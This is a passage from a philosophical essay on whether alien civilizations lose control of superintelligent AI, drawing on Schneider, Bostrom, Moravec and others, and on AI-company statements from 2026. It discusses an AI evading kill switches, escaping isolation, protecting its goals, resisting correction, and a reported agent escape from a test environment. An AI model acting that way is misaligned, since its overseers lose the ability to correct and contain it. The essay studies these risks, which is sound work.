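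Some people in this story have refused the upgrades, and these "naturals" now seem intellectually disabled to the enhanced. The enhanced person in the story supports their right to stay as they are, but the naturals could hardly enforce that right themselves. Although nobody in the story loses control of a machine, the naturals face much the same difficulty as the makers of a superintelligence. Their one advantage is that the enhanced began as human beings with human attachments and may have kept some of them.

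According to the blog Conscious Entities, *Alien Minds* allows for two routes to machine dominance. Robots may have "taken over the reins", which would be a loss of control, or people may have gradually turned themselves into robots, which would be a merger. Schneider does not need to choose between them, because the argument for superintelligent aliens works equally well with both. It would also work with superintelligent machines that take orders, a possibility the blog's summary does not mention.

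### Why a superintelligence would be hard to control

Schneider is the only one of these authors to name the control problem, and she explains why it is hard. The makers must choose moral principles for the machine, and she and Mandik point out that ethicists don't agree on the correct ones. The makers must then state those principles without leaving a loophole. Even if they do, a superintelligence could rewrite its own programming. If they try to contain it instead, it could get around a kill switch or escape an isolated computer, since by definition it is more intelligent than they are in every field.

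Choosing and stating the principles are alignment problems, while kill switches and isolation are means of control. Rewriting threatens both, but the argument from rewriting is weaker than it looks. A superintelligence might well be able to change its goals, but it would judge any change by the goals it already had, just as a mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that ended her love. Bostrom himself expects advanced agents to protect their final goals in most circumstances, as he writes in *Superintelligence*. A machine might still accidentally change a goal while redesigning itself. The tendency to protect goals also makes a mistake in the original goals more serious, because the machine would defend them just as firmly.

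Schneider explained the problem to UConn Today with Bostrom's example of a machine that "decides" it wants only to make paperclips and uses human cells as material. In Bostrom's book, people give the machine this goal so that it can run a factory. The difference is small but important for alignment, because the makers could have supplied a better goal in Bostrom's version but have no control over a goal the machine picks for itself.

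In the same interview, she remarked that Shostak, Dick and the physicist Paul Davies had argued for postbiological civilizations but "didn't discuss the new topic of superintelligence". This is fair if she meant Bostrom's theory, which appeared after their main texts, but less fair if she meant the idea itself. Dick wrote about machines far beyond biological intelligence, and Shostak about machines that soon surpass all of humanity put together, but they did not ask whether anyone could control such machines.

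Schneider's *Alien Minds* cites Bostrom but not Yudkowsky. Her *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach*, published two years later, also cites Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk.

### The case against sending signals

In Nautilus, Schneider first argues that the universe's greatest intelligences may be postbiological, then turns to the control problem. "Suppose I am right," she writes, and asks what would follow.

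Schneider uses the control problem as a warning about whom we might meet, but she could have used it earlier, to support the thesis itself. If every technological species builds a superintelligence, and nobody can control one, then machines rule wherever technology has gone far enough. This would supply a step the thesis otherwise lacks, from machines being more intelligent to machines being in charge. But the step depends on the problem being insoluble, or on hardly anyone solving it in time, and Schneider says only that many people worry it is insurmountable.

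The warning concerns Active SETI, the practice of sending messages to other stars. In 1974 Drake and Sagan used the Arecibo radio dish in Puerto Rico to send a message to a star cluster, and some scientists want to send more to the nearest stars. Schneider calls this "reckless when one considers the control problem". An alien AI might have goals that conflict with those of biological life, and it would be far more intelligent and durable than we are.

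Shostak would like to beam the entire internet into space, but Schneider thinks we should stay quiet even if there is only a 1 percent chance that a superintelligence could be harmful. They agree about much else, and both think a superintelligence would find us too dull to visit. Schneider asked UConn Today whether anyone would "cross the universe to interact with an ant". She and Shostak also wrote an article together, which she lists as *Goodbye, Little Green Men*.

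One percent may sound too small to settle the matter. If a message reached a hundred civilizations, however, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Against this, a harmful civilization is a reason for silence only if our message makes a difference to what it does. Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance of a harmful listener, and a 1 percent chance that it attacks because of the message and would otherwise have left us alone. The risk from transmitting is then

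$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in ten thousand. With eight billion people on Earth, that still comes to 800,000 expected deaths, which is a lot to pay for a conversation. So Schneider's advice can survive a large discount. It fails only if the message makes almost no difference at all.

Schneider's argument against contact may not apply to the paperclip maximiser she borrows from Bostrom, which would dismantle the Earth for its matter whether or not anyone here had a transmitter. Silence protects us only from a machine that responds to signs of intelligence, such as a Berserker or one that eliminates possible rivals. Schneider told Motherboard that if superintelligent aliens were interested in us, "we probably wouldn't be here". A signal is harmless if they already know about us and don't care, but it could be catastrophic if they haven't noticed us yet.

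Advocates of Active SETI answer that aliens can already detect our radio and radar. Schneider replies that these signals are weak and soon blend into the Galaxy's natural noise. This is reasonable for receivers like ours, but in the same essay she calls it "the height of hubris" to claim to foresee the abilities of a civilization millions of years ahead of us, and those abilities might include detecting faint signals. She could still argue that a planet is harder to find if it transmits less.

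Schneider's best support may be that humans would lose little by waiting. A civilization that has lasted a million years will very probably last another century. Humans could spend that century learning how dangerous superintelligence is, and then send the message if the danger turned out to be low.

Still, the control problem is an odd guide to how dangerous an alien machine would be to us, because it concerns the machine's relation to its makers, and we are not its makers. Even if every species in the Galaxy had solved the problem, a hostile one could order its perfectly obedient AI to harm us. And a machine that had escaped its makers long ago might be harmless or even kind.

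The control problem does add one kind of danger, because even a gentle species could have lost control of its AI and left something dreadful behind. If we ignored that possibility, we might judge aliens by what a biological species would sensibly choose, and a wise old species might seem safe.

### Lost control, or a firmer grip

Schneider, with HAL in mind, considers whether humans should avoid using sophisticated AI to explore space. She thinks a ban would be premature. She expects that by the time humans can send their own AIs to investigate the universe, either AI will have escaped human control and humans will not be starting any space projects, or humans will have "achieved a firmer grip on AI safety".

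She doesn't apply this choice to the aliens, although she thinks the technological developments on Earth "may have all happened before, elsewhere". If it does apply to them, older civilizations would have faced it long ago. Some would have lost control, and their machines might be exploring on their own. Others would have gained firmer control, and the makers, or whatever they had become, would be directing the exploration. Both groups would include superintelligent machines, so her claim about the most advanced minds would hold for either, but we could no longer assume that nobody controls those machines.

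If nine species in ten gained firmer control of their AI, the message from Earth would mostly reach machines under someone's control, and its reception would depend on the intentions of whoever controlled them. The remaining tenth could still justify caution, because Schneider's argument requires only a few dangerous civilizations. Her advice would therefore stand even if superintelligence could lead to either firmer control or loss of control, but superintelligence alone would not show that aliens had lost control of their AI.

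The dichotomy is also too simple. Makers might control some of their machines and not others, or keep control for ten thousand years and then lose it. Methods that keep machines under control while they explore the nearest planets may fail when machines spend millennia where their makers can't correct them.

Schneider has continued to work on both alien intelligence and AI safety. As of March 2026, her website described a completed three-year project with NASA on advanced alien intelligence as AI, and repeated her claim that the most intelligent alien life is likely to be superintelligent AI. It also listed a paper on superintelligence and AI safety and a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Kyle Killian, *AI Needs Guardrails and Global Cooperation*. Asking for guardrails on Earth makes sense only if they have some chance of working, and if they do, they may also have worked for some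 alien civilizations.

### Asking our own machines for advice

In Nautilus, Schneider suggests that humans may need to go through their own singularity, the point at which technological change outruns human understanding, before trying Active SETI. She writes that "our own superintelligent AIs will be able to inform us" about galactic AI safety and, since "it takes one to know one", about how to recognise superintelligence elsewhere.

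This advice would be valuable only if the machines were honest and on our side, so it presupposes that we have aligned them. I. J. Good placed the same condition on his ultraintelligent machine with his proviso that it be docile. A misaligned AI that wanted us to build a powerful transmitter might tell us that the Galaxy was safe, while one that wanted no competition might tell us that the Galaxy was dangerous, and we might find either report convincing.

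Schneider says we should not call attention to ourselves until we can be confident that superintelligent AI poses no threat to us. On a charitable reading, she means that we would consult it only after that point. This reading removes the contradiction, but the plan offers little if the control problem proves insurmountable. We would then never have an AI we could trust for advice, and our own AI would be a much greater worry than distant aliens.

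Even if an AI were aligned, people would have difficulty evaluating its advice about contact. Schneider and Mandik list how to evaluate the thoughts of vastly smarter beings among philosophy's future problems. If an aligned AI reported a 0.01 percent risk from transmitting, and supported this with an argument no human could follow, people would have to judge it by its record on questions they could check, and it would have no record on extraterrestrials. Even if they accepted the estimate, they might still have to decide for themselves whether contact was worth the risk, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how much danger to accept.

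### Schwitzgebel's reply

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, answered the essay on his blog on 21 December 2016 in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* He calls Schneider's argument for artificial aliens "simple and plausible" and is inclined to agree with it. As he restates it, AI is likely to outcompete biological life because it is faster, more durable, easier to repair and more tolerant of places like deep space. He refers readers to Bostrom for a catastrophic view and to Kurzweil for a rosy one.

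Schwitzgebel accepts the outcome without deciding between loss of control and merger. In using the word "outcompeted", he also assumes that the machines are rivals of their makers. But a machine that its owners control doesn't compete with them, though it may well ruin their competitors.

He disagrees with Schneider about consciousness. In 2015 she told UConn Today that intelligence without consciousness was possible but unlikely. By the time of the Nautilus essay she was more pessimistic. Humans use conscious attention mainly for new and difficult tasks. A superintelligence might have mastered everything, like an experienced driver on a familiar road, and so might find it efficient to do without consciousness.

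Schwitzgebel doubts that a superintelligence would run out of new problems. Mathematics contains problems of unlimited difficulty, and a machine with superintelligent rivals would always gain by being a little cleverer than them. He adds that a large system can act coherently only if its parts share information about the system's states, and several leading theories connect consciousness with this sharing.

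Schneider thinks machine consciousness matters for contact because a conscious machine could recognise consciousness in us and might value us for it. She notes that most people recoil from killing a chimp but not from eating an apple. But most people also believe that pigs are conscious, and many eat them anyway, so a conscious superintelligence might still harm us, depending on its goals.

Alignment comes up by name only in the comments under Schwitzgebel's post. A commenter whom he addresses as Eliezer, apparently Yudkowsky, expects no more than one superintelligence in a light cone (the region of space and time it could ever affect) if they are "nonaligned". The first to arise, even if only by six hours, would have a reason to prevent competitors for resources from emerging. That would give a machine a motive to act against a young civilization that it notices, a motive missing from Schneider's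 warning about signals. If the commenter is right, Schwitzgebel's argument about consciousness would also be in doubt, because the winner would have no rivals to outthink.

Schwitzgebel replied that a superintelligence that dominated the Earth would still be far from able to suppress every competitor in its light cone. He argued that its distant parts couldn't coordinate with each other and might split into competing superintelligences. If he is right, the machines would face their own control problem. Ćirković and Bradbury had raised a similar problem to explain why a complex civilization would hesitate to send an intelligent part of itself far away.

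Schwitzgebel's recent work gives another reason why a machine's origin matters. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that supposing we are conscious but equally sophisticated aliens are not would violate Copernican mediocrity, the principle that humans occupy no special position. In a June 2026 Nautilus interview, *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel says this default attribution of consciousness can fail, and he thinks it fails for present language models because their designers built them to mimic the outward signs of human consciousness. He now describes himself as somewhat sceptical that future AI could be conscious, a more guarded position than he held in 2016. By the same reasoning, a fluent and friendly message from an alien machine would be poor evidence that the machine was conscious if its makers had built it to imitate them.

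## Would creators hand over control willingly or merge with their machines?

A civilization can become post-biological without its machines revolting. Biological beings might gladly let their machines take over, or might gradually become machines themselves. Dick quotes Moravec and Kurzweil as predicting these outcomes. If either is right about other species, biological beings would no longer be in control. Dick, Shostak and Schneider mostly leave this change unexplained.

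### Mind children

In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) describes intelligent machines as children of our minds that will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". He expected them to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

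The comparison has some force, because people already leave the world to successors they can't control. Parents teach their children what they can but lose influence as they age, and the children come to hold opinions that would have appalled their great-grandparents. Hardly anyone thinks past generations should have been able to prevent this.

But parents give up little by leaving the world to their children, because they will die anyway. A species need not die, and might otherwise have governed itself for as long as its machines lasted. Children also resemble their parents because they inherit a human nature that nobody had to design, whereas a robot will share its makers' goals only if somebody works out how to make it do so. In his sentence, Moravec takes a solution to this alignment problem for granted. Without one, the makers would be leaving the world to machines that don't share their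 goals.

The appeal of the comparison may also depend on the species. An octopus mother dies around the time her eggs hatch. Intelligent beings with that life cycle might find it natural to make way for their creations, while beings that live for centuries and have few young might find it absurd.

### Merger by small steps

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the brain to extend people's thinking until the artificial part does nearly all of it. He writes that there will then be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether humans will control the machines, because the two will no longer be separate.

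People could merge with their machines without making a single major decision. A patient might accept an implant to restore a failing memory, a healthy colleague might buy a better one, and after some decades hardly anyone would work without one. People could reach Kurzweil's singularity through a long series of such purchases, none of which would look like the end of biological rule, although Fortune (2026) describes the singularity as an unmistakable break.

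Moravec's forecasts include merger too. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation until the mind is running on the machine. He wrote that when robots reason like humans, humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something quite new, depending on your point of view. These two descriptions have very different implications for control, since humanity would give up some control to a successor but might keep all of it by transforming itself.

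### Those who refuse

Neither forecast includes everybody. According to the synopsis of *Robot*, "many" of our descendants will choose to become machines. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) calls people who still think with their original neurons "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", or MOSHs. If 99 percent of eight billion people uploaded themselves, 80 million would remain.

Those 80 million refusers might end up in charge. When most of a country's people emigrate, the ones who stay inherit the government. The same would happen if the uploads lost interest in their planet, and its machines would go on taking orders from biological beings. Merger would end biological rule only if the uploads kept their political power and the refusers lost theirs.

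Copying could bring this about quickly. If every copy of an upload had a vote, and one upload and its copies doubled their number each day, then after 27 days there would be

$$2^{27} \approx 134\ \text{million}$$

of them, enough to outvote every remaining human. A society that foresaw this would presumably change its voting law first, and the people who wrote the new law would decide who ruled. Kurzweil imagines legislation in 2099 that protects the rights of MOSHs, which suggests that by then somebody else is making the laws.

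Moravec is blunter about what happens to biological people. In another part of the 1995 interview in the Elon University collection, he describes robots in space competing to pack ever more thought into matter, with a shell of this activity expanding towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he says. The handover would then be willing only for people who chose to become machines, since anyone who refused would lose control and end up dead or displaced.

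### Taking it back

A handover must also be permanent. If the makers can take their authority back whenever they like, they still have control as defined at the start, however much of the daily work they delegate.

Permanence matters even more over long periods. Let $a$ be the chance that a biologically ruled civilization hands over authority in a given century, and $b$ the chance that a machine-ruled one returns to biological rule. Over a very long time, the share of centuries under biological rule approaches

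$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 percent per century, biological beings rule half the time. For their share to fall to Dick's one in a million with $a$ still at 1 percent, $b$ has to be about one in a hundred million per century.

Such a small chance is believable if the makers have died out or forgotten how to run anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a similar worry. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him saying in November 2026 that people might "intentionally or accidentally" hand control of the future to far more capable systems and be unable to recover it.

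But the more certain a handover is to be permanent, the harder it is to see why creators would choose it. They could get most of the benefits by delegating while keeping the right to take back control if they had made a mistake. They would need another reason to give up that right, such as a belief that the machines are persons and that owning them is wrong. This might persuade a few species, but the thesis requires it to persuade nearly all of them.

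### The man left on the table

Schneider disputes that people could avoid these difficulties by becoming machines themselves instead of handing control to someone else. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) examines whether people could survive such changes. She uses a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment. He pays a company to scan his brain and give an android the same mental configuration. The android wakes with Jake's memories and believes it is Jake. But the original Jake is still alive and still ill, and he realizes that the android is someone else, who will have the long life he hoped to get.

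After the scan, two beings exist in different places with different futures, so they can't both be the one person who lay down. The man has Jake's body and brain and never left the room. If either is Jake, it seems to be the man, and the android is a copy.

If the android is only a copy when Jake survives the scan, it is still only a copy when the scanner destroys his brain, because the android is no different and Jake's death does not turn it into him. Schneider's explanation is that people, like other physical objects, follow a continuous path through space and time. The scan sends the android information about Jake's brain, not the brain itself.

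Gradual replacement leaves no original person behind, so this argument doesn't rule it out. But Schneider also worries that the changes may add up to too much. If your memories and ways of thinking make you who you are, a mind that has replaced most of them to become superintelligent may no longer be you. Nobody knows how much change is too much, and she recommends humility because a mistake could be fatal.

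Moravec and Kurzweil reply that a person is a pattern and that the material does not matter. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," Moravec writes in *Mind Children*. "The rest is mere jelly." Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. The water is constantly replaced, as are many of the atoms in a human body. If this slow, natural replacement is harmless, it is hard to say why doing it quickly and artificially would be fatal.

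The man on the table is a problem for this view, because the pattern now exists twice. Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he slept would not seem to be him, and that gradual replacement would end with much the same being. The philosopher Derek Parfit offers a solution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He agrees that one person can't be identical with two, but argues that what matters in survival is that somebody continues your memories, intentions and character, not that this person is identical with you. Two people can continue them as well as one.

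Parfit's answer gives Jake reason to welcome the android before the scan, but it is much less comforting for the man who gets up afterwards. If the company proposed to kill him on the grounds that his pattern was safe, he would probably object, and it's hard to dismiss his objection as mere confusion. The dispute remains open, and a species could start uploading without settling it.

If Schneider is right, a species that tried to merge with its machines by uploading would die, and machines with its memories would replace it. Its members would have consented to a merger they expected to survive. Experience would not correct the mistake, because every upload would sincerely report that the procedure had worked, and the people who had died could not contradict it.

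The replacement might still be well aligned, because an accurate copy of a kind person would be kind whether or not it was the same person. If the pattern view is right, someone could also survive many small upgrades but end up wanting things that would have horrified them at the start.

### Whose goals does the implant have?

Even a merger that everyone survives leaves the alignment problem unsolved. If implants did 99.9 percent of a person's thinking, the brain would supply wishes and the implants would work out how to fulfil them, much as a separate AI assistant would. Someone, probably the manufacturer, would still have to specify what counts as fulfilling a wish. The manufacturer might also be able to change that specification with an update.

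A badly specified implant is in one respect more dangerous than a badly specified assistant. Control depends on somebody noticing that a result is wrong, and after a merger the machine may influence that person's judgement. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could at least see that he didn't want so many bottles, but an implant with access to his preferences could make him want them even if they bankrupted him.

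Plain uploading is safer in this respect, because a copied mind already has its own goals and nobody has to write new ones. But whoever owns the computer can pause the mind, edit it or make many obedient copies. Unless the upload controls its own hardware, others can rewrite it in a way they couldn't when it had a biological body.

The order of events on Earth also counts against merger. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", but nobody has uploaded a human mind. If other species developed these technologies in the same order, they had separate, very capable machines long before they could merge with them, and had to control those machines in the meantime.

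### What the builders of AI say they want

Humans are the only species anyone can observe building advanced AI, and in 2026 many of the people building it said publicly that they did not want to be succeeded by it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather go without superintelligence than lose "humanity's control over its own future" by creating it. Under their proposal, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one.

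Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is an objection to Moravec's handover even if the machines share our values, as he assumes.

By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. However, he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI.

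In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

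In September Microsoft published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft of rules for its own models. The draft describes "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligence as one of the greatest challenges humanity has faced (MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends the code to guide development from 2027. Dick's discussion of moral brakes leaves out this kind of restraint.

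### People who welcome succession

Altman told the New York Times in November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", but that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or advocate it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

The best known of them may be Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and reward. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to embrace and prepare for the succession. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He thinks we can choose whether to regard these AIs with pride as our offspring or with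 horror as aliens.

Sutton states the premise that Dick leaves out, that power goes to the most intelligent. But he supports it mainly by calling it inevitable, and much of the work on controlling AI is an attempt to make it false. His point about authority also counts against describing succession as a handover, because if nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can give away its control. Even if people were proud of the succession afterwards, that would not mean they had agreed to it.

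The writer Daniel Faggella would step aside only for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to determine the future. This would be a true handover if people could recognise such a machine, but they would have to correctly judge the values of something much cleverer than themselves on the first attempt.

A willing handover requires nearly everyone's agreement, but a few advocates of succession in a single laboratory could release a machine that nobody could recall. Everyone outside the laboratory would experience that as a loss of control.

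### How far the words predict conduct

OpenAI's record is a reason for caution. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence, and that doing so might require something like a global surveillance regime. This is compatible with the 2026 statement, because a company can refuse to build something even if it can't stop others from building it. But such a refusal would not keep humanity in control.

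Also in 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the responsible team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left complaining that safety had taken a back seat, a dispute covered in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Altman and Brockman now say the purpose of building AI is to maximize empowerment. In *Our principles*, however, OpenAI reserves the right to change its operating principles and says it can imagine periods when it has to trade off some human empowerment.

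Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. A competitor or journalist could in principle check whether it kept that promise. The commitment never to build superintelligence on the wrong terms is much harder to check, because OpenAI has not said where the first limit lies, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

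Critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised 2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for not building superintelligence at all and building other kinds of AI instead.

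Meanwhile, the race to build more advanced AI continues. Aguirre put investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same statement that asks for limits. According to the employees who signed the July letter, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so good intentions may not be enough to slow the race.

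The builders' statements are fair evidence that most of the people closest to the technology don't want to hand over control. They are a poor guide to whether those people will keep it, since builders have so far paused work for weeks but have not refused to continue. If machines come to rule the Earth in the near future, it will probably be against the stated wishes of most of the people who built them. Humans might feel differently after a few centuries of living with reliable machines, and another species might too.

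## Would creators lose control against their will?

The older SETI literature contains one explicit argument that machines would inevitably come to rule the Earth even if most of the people building AI wanted to stay in charge. It comes from *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), by Roger MacGowan of the US Army Missile Command in Alabama and Frederick Ordway of the General Astronautics Research Corporation.

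### The argument of 1966

According to MacGowan and Ordway, makers could avoid domination by their automata only by keeping the machines stupid and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories. Wiping their memories presumably guards against learning, which might make the machines more intelligent.

Their argument has four premises:

1. Computers can think.
2. A society that keeps developing them will end up with automata more intelligent than itself.
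3. Automata more intelligent than their makers will dominate them.
4. Nothing can prevent this except keeping the automata stupid and forgetful.

MacGowan and Ordway gave the first premise careful attention. Arthur C. Clarke's *Playboy* essay *The Mind of the Machine* (1968) quotes them as asserting "without reservation" that a general-purpose digital computer can think, under any explicit definition of thinking. Malamud, in *Is anybody out there?*, a 1967 review for *Physics Today*, found their account of the thinking process much more detailed than the one in a rival book by Shklovsky and Sagan. The second premise was a bold forecast in 1966 and is much easier to believe now. The passage that Dick quotes gives no reasons for the third or fourth.

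The fourth passage could have fixed Dick's argument. If makers can keep control only by limiting the intelligence of what they make, then every society that follows his Intelligence Principle loses control. Dick knew both claims but used the passage only as an early forecast of what AI would become.

This repair depends on the word "only". A machine whose aim was to serve human beings, as Good had recommended in 1959, could be brilliant and remember everything without dominating anyone. MacGowan and Ordway are right only if the alignment problem has no solution, so that nobody can ever reliably give a machine such an aim, and if other means of control, such as setting machines to watch each other, also fail.

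The proposed remedy would also require the makers to give up much of what they built the machines for. If a society clears its machines' memories every month, no machine can work on a problem for longer than a month. The makers would always be tempted to delay the next clearing.

### Shklovsky and the Byurakan conference

MacGowan and Ordway expected the creators to survive under the rule of their creations. Malamud counted MacGowan and Ordway among the writers who were "clearly optimistic" that intelligence does not usually destroy itself. Shklovsky was more pessimistic, and his 1965 warning about artificial beings described a crisis that "may well prove fatal". Charbonneau traces the warning to *Soviet Life*, a Soviet government magazine for American readers.

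Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in their history of Soviet SETI, call Shklovskii's 1962 book the foundation of the field in the USSR. In the words Charbonneau quotes, he doesn't explain how the crisis would kill people. He could mean that the machines would revolt or that rival states would fight over them. His 1966 book with Sagan is calmer, at least in the passage she quotes, where artificial beings improve themselves, live longer than people and otherwise "hardly differ from men".

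If MacGowan and Ordway were right, the Galaxy would be full of machines ruling biological beings, but it would be silent if Shklovsky's crisis usually destroyed the machines too.

In September 1971, American and Soviet scientists held their first joint conference on SETI at Byurakan in Soviet Armenia. They gave one afternoon to AI and how it might, in Charbonneau's words, "revolutionize or destroy our world". A letter from Cornell University (1971) about the preparations says the discussions would be largely informal and expresses hope that Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a British chemist who had moved into AI research, would attend.

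Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took part. He had already raised the question of control in a remark that Clarke quotes in his 1968 essay. Minsky said that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called that last phrase ominous and complained that hardly any study of computers had faced it. (Dick wondered whether Clarke had suffered a failure of imagination about AI. The essay suggests otherwise.)

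John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, discussed the same question that summer in *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, a draft about interstellar communication. McCarthy (1971) says that people will very likely make programs more intelligent than themselves, "unless we decide not to for some reason". He says he doesn't know whether we will then limit the machines or in some sense merge with them. Two of the leading AI researchers of the time thus left open a question about control that two space engineers considered settled.

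### Why the question disappeared

The question seems to have faded without being refuted. Dick blames bad timing for the neglect of artificial aliens, because Shklovsky and Sagan's book came out in the same year as MacGowan and Ordway's and overshadowed it. Shklovsky and Sagan did include a chapter on AI, but Dick finds it very general and lost among more exciting chapters on biological beings. Malamud's review supports Dick's account. Malamud mentions thinking automata only once, in an outline that fits both books, and leaves out the prediction that they will dominate their makers.

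Another reason, according to Clarke, is that the computers of 1968 were so plainly inferior to people, and sent out so many absurd bills, that they created "a false sense of security". The Cold War gave SETI researchers a more pressing danger to think about, and Charbonneau shows how much nuclear weapons shaped their ideas about how civilizations end.

These reasons explain the decades after 1966 better than the period after 2003, when Dick revived the idea of artificial aliens and quoted the old warning. I suspect his Intelligence Principle had by then made the question of control easy to miss. MacGowan and Ordway's claim was about who would be in charge, whereas the Principle is about how intelligent things become. Ćirković and Bradbury adopted the Principle from Dick, and they could advise on where to search without asking who would be in charge.

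### What would have to hold everywhere

Three later arguments could supply what MacGowan and Ordway's third and fourth premises lack. One is based on competition, another on machines that resist correction, and the last on institutions that stop needing people.

An argument that every civilization loses control of its AI has to meet a high standard. In 2008 Bostrom set out two conditions that a technology must meet to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, and *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes them. Virtually all advanced civilizations must discover the technology, and its discovery must lead "almost universally to existential disaster". The same conditions apply to loss of control, with a permanent loss of authority in place of the disaster.

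Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a study of possible extraterrestrial life, doubts that every advanced species would develop machines very far. He writes that taboos, mineral shortages or lack of need might stop some of them. The claim that civilizations would lose control of their machines against their will is harder to defend. It would be easier to defend for most civilizations than for all of them, but it would still need some evidence about how often makers fail to keep control.

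### Competition that punishes restraint

Dick's warning about peril hints at an argument from competition. Supervision takes time and money, so those who do without it pull ahead of those who insist on it.

Even a small cost could be decisive. Suppose that two states have economies of equal size. One lets its machines act alone and grows by 5 percent a year. The other makes people approve every important decision and grows by 4 percent. After a century, the first economy is

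$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.04}\right)^{100} \approx 2.6$$

times as large as the second, and after five centuries about 120 times as large. The cautious state may be conquered, or give up its caution, long before then.

For rivalry to make creators lose control everywhere, unsupervised machines must outperform supervised ones even after counting the damage from their mistakes. A state whose economy grows by 5 percent a year and collapses once a century would do worse than its careful neighbour. Rivals must also be unable to agree on a limit and enforce it. And the rivalry must last until the loss of control is permanent, because a state that has defeated all its competitors can supervise its machines again without falling behind, if the machines don't prevent it.

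Some civilizations may have no internal rivalry. McCarthy points out that a civilization could be a single intelligence that has absorbed more and more of its planet, rather than the many independent beings with their own goals that people tend to picture. Such a being would have no one to race against unless it met another civilization.

Freitas quotes a harsher version from James Wesley, who argued that machines evolve under the same laws as carbon-based life, compete with it and "will make carbon-based life extinct". Whether this follows depends on who does the selecting. Freitas distinguishes "directed" evolution, in which biological beings design the machines and discard the models they dislike, from "participative" evolution, in which an artificial intellect directs the changes. Under directed evolution, the machines that survive are the ones that suit their makers.

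Freitas guesses that participative evolution runs about a hundred times faster than directed evolution, so makers in a hurry have a motive to allow it. But he defines it as beginning when the biological race "turns over its executive functions" to the machine. Wesley's struggle for survival can therefore explain only what happens to makers after they give up control, and the rivalry between makers is needed to explain how they came to give it up.

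### Machines that resist correction

Schneider argues that control is hard, partly because a superintelligence could get around a kill switch, which suggests that a machine could resist its makers. According to another argument, it might try to resist them even if nobody had given it any wish to survive.

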